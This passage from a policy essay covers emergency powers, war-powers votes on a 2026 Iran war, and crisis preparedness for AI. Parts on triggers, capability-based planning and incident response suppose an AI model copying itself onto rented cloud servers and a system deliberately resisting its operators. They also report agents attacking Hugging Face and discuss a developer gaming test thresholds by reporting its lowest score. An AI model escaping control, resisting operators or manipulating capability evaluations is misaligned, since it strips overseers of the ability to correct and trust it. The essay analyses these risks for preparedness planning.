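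Oren Gross would rather keep emergency powers out of the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he suggests that officials facing an extreme danger may openly break the law, after which the public either ratifies what they did or punishes them. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. He defended the decision to Congress, which authorised such suspensions two years later. Gross's approach avoids creating permanent legal powers that a worse president could use, but voters may forgive an official whose reckless decision happened to succeed.

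### Ackerman's escalator

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to give the president emergency powers that would be hard to prolong. Under his plan, set out in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the president could act alone for a week or so after a major terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the powers for two months. The next two-month extension would require 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman called this the "supermajoritarian escalator". South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension and 60% for any later one.

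Suppose a chamber has 100 members, all of whom vote, and an attack takes place on 1 March.

| Powers continue from | Votes needed | Opponents who can end them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None | None |
| 8 March | 51 | 50 |
| 8 May | 60 | 41 |
| 8 July | 70 | 31 |
| 8 September, then every two months | 80 | 21 |

If the president's party has 55 seats, it can win the March vote alone. It needs five opposition votes in May, 15 in July and 25 in September, so the president has to show the opposition convincing evidence that the danger remains. If 85 members support the powers in March, 72 in May and 66 in July, the powers end on 8 July because the July vote requires 70, even though nearly two-thirds of members still want to keep them.

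That result is a problem if the danger is real. In an epidemic that lasts two years, 21 members could end powers that the other 79 still think necessary, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. A majority could respond by passing an ordinary law for the longer term, but the government could also use such a law to avoid the escalator. France ended its two-year state of emergency in November 2017, just after its parliament wrote several of the powers into permanent law.

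A frightened legislature may also meet every voting threshold. In July 2016, eight months into the French emergency and days after a lorry attack in Nice, the National Assembly extended it by 489 votes to 26, with 85% of all 577 members in favour. David Cole, in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), objected that Ackerman's proposal would allow the government to detain people without any evidence against them. Legislators are a weak protection against such detention when most detainees belong to an unpopular minority and most voters have nothing to fear.

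Ackerman's escalator also depends on the opposition being free to vote. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote was 444 to 94, or 83% of the votes cast, which would have met the escalator's highest threshold. But the government had arrested or driven into hiding all 81 Communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats, and 444 was only 69% of the full membership. Thresholds should therefore be set as a share of all members, including those who are absent.

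Finally, the escalator limits how long a power lasts but has no effect on the first week. It offers no protection against an irreversible decision, such as a nuclear launch. A safeguard against that would have to require someone's consent beforehand.

### Emergency constitutions and disaster deaths

In *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found that constitutions giving the executive more advantages in an emergency were associated with more deaths in natural disasters of similar severity, even though emergency powers are supposed to save lives.

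They measure those advantages with the Index of Emergency Powers, which *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes as a way to compare countries and periods. The index has six parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Three concern how easily the executive can declare an emergency: who declares it, who has to consent, and which events justify it. The other three concern the powers the executive gains to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to seize property or censor the media. The average of these last three is the measure of executive advantage.

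The main analysis covers up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. In simplified form, it estimates

$$\ln K = \alpha + \beta \ln A + \gamma E + \delta X + \varepsilon,$$

where *K* is the number of people killed, *A* the number affected, *E* the score for emergency powers, and *X* a set of controls such as income, population and type of government. The coefficient $\gamma$ is positive for executive advantage, and the power to suspend rights accounts for most of the result. The overall score for how easily an executive can declare an emergency had no clear relationship with deaths.

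After larger disasters, governments with more emergency advantages also violated people's physical rights more, for instance through torture or political imprisonment. Bjørnskov and Voigt attribute this to some governments using a disaster as a pretext for other aims. The results are less consistent on whether making emergencies easier to declare harms rights.

It is doubtful that the emergency powers caused the extra deaths. A country whose leaders wrote themselves sweeping powers may also have corrupt building inspectors or poor hospitals, and the study's controls capture such differences only roughly. The study also mostly compares different countries rather than the same country before and after a constitutional change. Some forms of reverse causation can be ruled out, because governments don't choose when an earthquake happens. Disaster-prone countries also did not have noticeably more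 permissive constitutions.

The results were also similar whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers killed people, the extra deaths should be concentrated in declared emergencies. The estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise, so this remains possible, but a general difference between countries would explain the pattern at least as well. The finding is better evidence against the claim that broad powers save lives than for the claim that they cost lives.

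Constitutional limits also work only if governments obey them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules than democracies, and declarations were more often unlawful after political turmoil than after natural disasters. For emergencies prompted by domestic events, countries with two legislative chambers had more unlawful declarations than countries with one, perhaps because governments that have to persuade a second chamber are more tempted to bypass both.

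### How Congress lost its veto

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that they gave the president access to about 470 statutory powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which originally let the two houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president.

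The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had allowed him to remain in the country. The House, using a power in immigration law, voted on its own to overturn that decision. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution does not meet this standard because it passes both houses but does not go to the president. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 statutes with a legislative veto.

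In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. The last step of Ackerman's escalator requires 80 percent approval to extend an emergency, so 21 senators could end it by voting against an extension.

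Donald Trump tested the amended law in February 2019, when he declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Congress voted to end the emergency, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The emergency would have ended if continuing it had required a majority in each house.

The Act ends every emergency after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. Congress has never ended an emergency without the president's agreement. Joe Biden initially opposed a resolution to end the Covid-19 emergency, but he signed it in April 2023, closing the emergency a month early.

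According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, most state legislatures that can end a governor's emergency have to end all of it or none. A legislature that objects to one closure order would have to cancel the evacuation orders too. Letting legislators revoke a single power would make their threats to intervene more credible, because they could act without cancelling measures they support.

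### The votes on the Iran war

Congress designed a similar veto for wars in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over Richard Nixon's veto. The resolution requires the president to report hostilities within 48 hours and then to end them within 60 days, plus up to 30 more to withdraw troops, unless Congress authorises the hostilities. Section 5(c) lets Congress order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution.

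The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without a vote in Congress. On 3 June the House passed H.Con.Res. 86, a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw US forces from the hostilities, by 215 to 208, with four Republicans in favour (House Republican Cloakroom, *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 3, 2026*, 2026). The Senate adopted it on 23 June by 50 to 48, according to the Congressional Record (2026). CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* reports that no such measure had passed both chambers before.

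The resolution had no practical force because it never went to the president. Before the vote, Senator Jim Risch, a Republican, told colleagues that the Supreme Court had held the procedure unconstitutional and that Trump would ignore the result. East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who wrote the resolution, insisted it was binding. One argument for his view is that the *Chadha* case concerned a power Congress had delegated to the executive, whereas the constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress itself. The Court has never ruled on section 5(c), but most lawyers assume that the reasoning in *Chadha* applies to it.

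The next day, the Senate voted 50 to 47 against taking up a joint resolution, which would have become law if Trump had signed it or Congress had overridden his veto, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 851* (2026).

The 60-day limit did not end the war either. The first 60 days ran out on 1 May, but Trump said the limit no longer applied because he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. Attacks had continued, however, and US forces were blockading Iranian ports. He resumed strikes on 7 July, two weeks after the Senate vote. Khaleej Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran hostilities resumed on July 7* (2026) reports that his administration regarded this as the start of a new 60-day period. On that reading, a president could fight for 59 days, pause and begin again. The FRONTIER Act's ban on repeat provisional orders would prevent a similar workaround with AI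 models.

Courts have been reluctant to enforce the limit. In September an Iranian-American group asked a federal judge to declare the war unconstitutional. According to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*, judges have often dismissed such cases, either because they considered the dispute a political one for the elected branches to settle or because the plaintiffs could not show a specific injury. This is close to the deference Posner and Vermeule recommend, but after seven months an emergency no longer justified it.

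Support for ending the war also slipped in the Senate. Later resolutions failed 49 to 50 in September and 48 to 51 in November, as Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. Bill Cassidy, one of the four Republicans who had voted for the June resolution, opposed both.

Ackerman designed his escalator for terrorist attacks, but these votes give a rough idea of what it would have done. Continuing the war would have required 60 Senate votes from early May and 80 by November. Only 48 senators voted against ending it in June and only 51 in November, though others might have supported the war if their vote had decided whether it continued. The president would have had to win over at least nine more senators, whereas under the existing law he could ignore a majority of both houses.

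### Cutting off the money

Congress has more leverage when the president needs it to act. Government funding works like a sunset clause because it expires unless Congress renews it. In June 1973 Nixon vetoed a bill that would have cut off money for bombing Cambodia. Congress threatened to attach the cutoff to other spending bills he needed, and he accepted a deadline of 15 August, when the bombing stopped.

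Democrats are considering the same approach to Iran. By November 2026 the war was "at a simmer", with occasional strikes and a continuing blockade, according to CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war*. *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) explains that even after January the Democrats will need Republican help to overcome a Senate filibuster, and will be far short of the votes to override a veto. They will therefore need to attach any limit to a bill Trump wants. Several Democratic senators would start with the funding that runs out on 11 December.

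Rosa DeLauro, who is due to chair the House Appropriations Committee, opposes using that deadline because a shutdown would close other parts of the government and might not end the war. A narrower option would be to refuse the extra $80 billion that the Pentagon requested in June, mostly for the war (Los Angeles Times, *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution*, 2026). That would leave other services open, but the Pentagon could probably keep up a blockade for some time with money it already has.

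A president might also disobey a spending ban. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, points out that Congress cannot itself force the executive to follow a statute and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. A ban would still be harder to ignore than the June resolution, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

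## Plans, triggers and staff prepared before a crisis

Congress argued over the Iran war for months after the fighting began, when the president already held most of the advantages. Before a crisis, governments can train people and settle some questions, such as when to act and who will be in charge.

### Deciding in advance when to act

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a specified action when met. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements, according to a March 2026 report by Chatham House, a London policy institute, so nobody has to persuade a minister that the bank has become dangerous.

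Plans for AI risks usually take the form of if-then commitments. A developer or government names a dangerous capability and the safeguards required once a model has it, without having to predict when that will happen. For example, if a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the developer must secure the model against theft and misuse before releasing it.

People may still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a commitment covers any model that scores at least 50% on a test of hacking skill. If a model's true score is 55% and each run of the test has a standard error of five percentage points, the model will score below 50% on about 16% of runs. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, its chance of avoiding the trigger rises to about 40%.

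A regulator could prevent this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and using the average. It could also lower the trigger to 45%, which would cut the chance of missing this model on a single run to about 2%. But a less capable model with a true score of 45% would then set off the trigger half the time.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins can also weaken cooperation. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked groups of volunteers to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Groups that knew fairly precisely how much they needed often raised it. When the amount was very uncertain, many volunteers contributed less, and the groups almost always failed to raise enough.

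AI developers face a similar problem because each fears that the others will not stop. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ widely and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. They add that Anthropic's latest safety policy makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify. They therefore want governments to check and enforce these commitments.

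A trigger can also take effect too late. Since 1991, US regulators have had to restrict banks whose capital falls below set levels. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that this requirement had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund, because a bank's capital often falls only after its loans have gone bad.

In 2017 the World Bank issued pandemic bonds to get money quickly to poor countries. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020, because too few people had died in a second country. For Covid-19 they paid out in April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. Investors stood to lose their money if the bonds paid out, so they had an interest in conditions that were hard to meet. An AI developer negotiating a threshold for its own models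 would also have an interest in making it hard to meet.

People may change their behaviour because they know where a trigger is. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began to halt trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt. Regulators then suspended the rule.

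*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for AI accidents, such as agents competing for resources faster than people can supervise them. Cutting the connection between the agents should end the problem. A system deliberately resisting its operators would adapt, so for those cases the paper prefers a planned series of steps that officials authorise one at a time, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks and, at worst, the power supply. Officials would hesitate to cut the power if hospitals and food supplies could not survive it, so protecting those services beforehand makes the plan more believable.

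Governments can prepare laws and treaties in the same way. Chatham House suggests emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions, with limits set by the courts and strict transparency rules. It also recommends drafting international agreements before there is enough support to sign them. American negotiators had a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. However, a draft saves time only once governments want an agreement.

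### Handing decisions to independent bodies

Politicians can also give a decision to people whose jobs do not depend on the next election. Central banks are the best-known example. Before an election, a government is tempted to cut interest rates because the extra jobs come quickly and most of the inflation comes later. Alesina and Summers found in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and did not clearly grow more slowly. This is only a correlation, since a public that strongly dislikes inflation might demand both low inflation and an independent bank.

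Central banks can also act quickly. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. It already had the staff, the money and the legal power, which dated from 1932. On 20 September the Treasury asked Congress for a $700 billion rescue fund. The House voted it down on 29 September, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October.

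An independent body can lose powers if the public thinks it has misused them. The Federal Reserve failed to see how dangerous the mortgage market had become before the 2008 financial crisis, and many voters resented its rescues of financial companies. In 2010 Congress barred the Fed from using its emergency lending power to save a single company.

An independent AI regulator could rule on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Chatham House suggests giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, since they already test models and have agreements with developers. Such bodies would be harder to hold to account than a central bank. Anyone can check published inflation figures against a central bank's target, but no similar figure exists for the safety of an AI model. Much of these bodies' expertise would also have to come from the companies they regulate.

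Parliamentary committees for the future are a milder approach. Finland's parliament set one up in 1993, and Lithuania and Chile later created similar bodies. The Finnish committee studies long-term trends and responds to the government's report on the future, but does not normally handle legislation.

Almost nothing is known about whether these committees improve the response to a crisis. Few countries have them, and those that do differ in many other ways. Finland had a large stockpile of medical supplies when Covid-19 arrived, but it came from an emergency supply system built up during the Cold War, long before the country's committee existed. Such bodies can also disappear easily. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not appoint a successor when the first one's term ended.

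### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning starts from the actions a government may need to take rather than from the most likely danger. For example, an unreleased AI model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can plan for this without knowing how likely it is, by asking who would notice, which agency would take charge, and which law would let that agency order the cloud company to cut the model off.

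In an August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues tried this method on four kinds of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether somebody intended the outcome, whether few or many people had access to the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Choosing scenarios from across the eight combinations prevents planners from writing eight versions of the same scenario. The full library has 28 scenarios.

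The researchers listed 65 capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

- **Applicable.** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable.** Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessary.** Would the response fail without it?

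The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about most.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, effectiveness is at least 2, and harm is at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness is 3 and harm is at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and harm is 1 |
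| Load-bearing | It is necessary and effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

Suppose raters decide that cutting off cloud computing is necessary to stop the escaped model. They give it 3 for effectiveness and 2 for harm because other customers would lose service. The capability would count under the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules but not the do-no-harm rule. It would count under the worst-case rule only if the escape threatened human survival.

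In the pilot, getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start on both without first agreeing on how much risk to accept. Coordination is useful in many crises but seldom ends one by itself. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing models already in use.

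Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready. A government that prepared only half of them might gain very little in such a scenario.

These findings illustrate the method and are not a basis for a budget. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Other experts might disagree, especially about actions that no government has tried. The method also assumes a generally competent government and does not cover when to start investing.

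The UK could build on its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered 23 response capabilities and used a red team for the first time to look for weaknesses. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no department was responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

### Exercises that changed little

An exercise can test whether people are able to carry out a plan. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic in the UK. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were insufficient for such a pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. It did not publish the report until October 2020.

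Completing the list would have helped with problems such as the strain on social care, but Cygnus began with the virus already widespread, so it did not test containment. Alice, a smaller exercise held earlier in 2016, was closer to what was needed. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and participants asked for a briefing on how South Korea had handled its own outbreak.

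The US health department ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus back from China, and it killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and a shortage of protective equipment. The first US case of Covid-19 came three months later, which left enough time to decide who would lead a response, though not to build factories for protective equipment. But the government was still changing who was in charge after the virus arrived. The vice president took over leadership of the response from the health secretary in February 2020, and the emergency management agency took over coordination in March.

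### What Taiwan and South Korea did differently

In April 2003, Taiwan's authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside after SARS spread through it. The following year the government opened a permanent command centre for epidemics and rewrote its disease control law. On 31 December 2019, officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms, three weeks before Taiwan's first confirmed case. Taiwan, with 23 million people, recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020.

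South Korea had 186 cases of MERS and 38 deaths in 2015, after a traveller visited several clinics and hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, and the public was furious. Legislators then gave health officials access to patients' phone and bank card records for contact tracing and required them to tell the public where patients had been. The government also hired more disease investigators and created a way to approve new tests quickly in an emergency.

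On 17 December 2019, South Korean specialists happened to rehearse an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia in a family that had returned from China. In late January, officials asked companies to develop Covid tests and approved the first on 4 February. South Korea, with about 52 million people, recorded roughly 900 Covid deaths in 2020.

These lessons may have lasted for several reasons. The deaths had embarrassed both governments, which gave voters a reason to check whether anything changed. Legislators put many of the changes into law and funded permanent staff, so the work did not depend on one minister's interest. The next danger was another coronavirus, so the new procedures fitted it.

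A country that has been through one disaster can still be unprepared for the next. After SARS killed 44 people there, Canada created a national public health agency in 2004. But in 2019 its respected system for detecting foreign outbreaks had largely stopped issuing alerts, and the government threw away about two million expired masks from one warehouse without replacing them. Taiwan was also less prepared for problems it had not faced during SARS. Few of its people had been vaccinated against COVID-19 when a serious outbreak began in May 2021.

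Geography may also explain part of the success. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could screen nearly everyone who arrived. These two countries were picked because they did well, so their results cannot show how much of the success came from what they had learned.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months, to address one cause of Britain's failure. Legislators could then ask why a recommendation had not been fully carried out. The same rule could apply to AI exercises, provided officials could leave weaknesses an attacker might use out of the published findings.

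*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls for regular exercises that include AI companies and for a formal review after each incident. Such arrangements seem to be rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in post-incident reviews and cross-border exercises. Governments may have arrangements they do not publicise, so the true number could be higher.

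### Experts who can start within days

A government with a good plan may still lack qualified people to carry it out. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, reports that even the faster ways of hiring experts into the US government routinely take three to six months. If the government had started hiring on 11 July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face began, the first recruits would have arrived around 11 October. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year.

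Each hiring route has a gap. One lets the government share the cost of an expert with the expert's employer, but excludes for-profit companies, where much of the knowledge is. Another admits people from those companies but bars them from work that regular staff already do. Many AI experts can't get a security clearance because they are not US citizens. Others own shares in AI companies and would have to sell them to do a few weeks' work.

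The institute's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances and train together regularly. Paying 200 reservists $1,500 a day each to train for ten days a year would cost $3 million, compared with $80 million to employ 200 permanent specialists at $400,000 each. But AI companies would want their best people back in the same emergency, and an OpenAI engineer should not lead an investigation of OpenAI. A reserve would therefore need enough people from universities, non-profits and rival companies. Cheaper steps include listing the experts that agencies already have and paying contractors to remain on call.

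Experts can only respond to a danger that somebody reports to them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which employees fear that their company is losing control of a model but do not know whom to contact. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular interviews with developers' employees, and government inspectors who work inside the companies.

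US nuclear plants have resident inspectors, who give the regulator a daily view of each plant but can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, although inspectors had been on site for years.

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes an office in the Commerce Department to receive reports of dangerous capabilities. If a company's testers found that their model could break into the software that runs power stations, they would tell the office, which would alert the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency could then help operators repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The office would cost $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000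 per report.

Amazon could have reported its findings about Fable 5 to such an office. Instead, the White House learned of them through a remark on a phone call. But the proposal relied partly on an executive order that required developers to report test results, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Without a new legal duty to report, the office would learn only what companies chose to tell it.

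A crisis response also needs someone in charge. CNAS recommended in November 2025 that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, lead on AI risks across the government, but Trump's June 2026 order only requires other agencies to consult CAISI. Gruetzemacher cites two 2025 RAND frameworks for responding to a loss of control over AI, both of which focus on organisational readiness and coordination. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis now. This needs little money but may still be difficult, because each agency could lose some of its authority.

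### From the Moscow hotline to an AI channel

During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, a teleprinter line that opened that August. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other side time to translate carefully and made hasty remarks less likely.

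American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the US aircraft heading towards it were on a rescue mission. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Nobody can prove that the hotline prevented a wider conflict, but it clearly let Johnson explain the flights sooner.

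A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defense secretary, although a direct telephone link had connected the two militaries since 2008.

The United States and China announced a similar channel for AI after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American statement refers to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one to AI incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the proposal before the summit covered warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world. It would also have let each country tell the other when one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack.

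A government that receives such a message has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a hospital's computers fail and officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If the other country would report 80% of accidents and falsely claim an accident after 20% of attacks, its message raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%. If it would also claim an accident after 80% of attacks, the probability stays at 50%. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more believable, because an attacker who sent one would give up surprise.

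Little is known about how the channel will work. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

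Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. A likely case would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country.

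The 2026 incidents support his point about domestic reporting. OpenAI took about nine days to recognise that the agents that had attacked Hugging Face were its own. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, Washington would have had nothing to send through the channel during that time. If Beijing had asked whether the United States was responsible, an honest official might have wrongly said no.

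The rivalry that the channel is meant to make safer may also weaken it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Reporting an accident also reveals something about what a country's models can do, so each side has a reason to stay silent. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would build that habit with little effort and show whether messages were being answered.

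### Matching each design to a problem

| Design | Delay or error it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments and other triggers | Long arguments over whether to act | Mixed: finance and disaster funding offer experience, but some triggers worked late or badly |
| Independent agencies | Slow decisions and pressure from elections | Moderate for central banks; untested for AI |
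| Futures committees | Neglect of distant dangers | Very weak: almost nothing is known about their effect on crises |
| Capability-based planning | Preparing for the wrong danger | Weak for AI: one small pilot |
| Exercises | Unclear roles and hidden flaws in plans | Good for finding flaws; weak for getting governments to fix them |
| Permanent laws and staff after an outbreak | Late detection and slow implementation | Moderate: Taiwan and South Korea did well, but had other advantages |
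| Reserve of outside experts | Too few people to interpret and respond | Strong that normal hiring is too slow; a reserve for AI is untested |
| Reporting office and resident inspectors | Warnings that never reach the government | Weak for AI: mostly by analogy with cybersecurity and nuclear plants |
| Hotlines | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Moderate for Moscow and Washington; none yet for the US-China AI channel |
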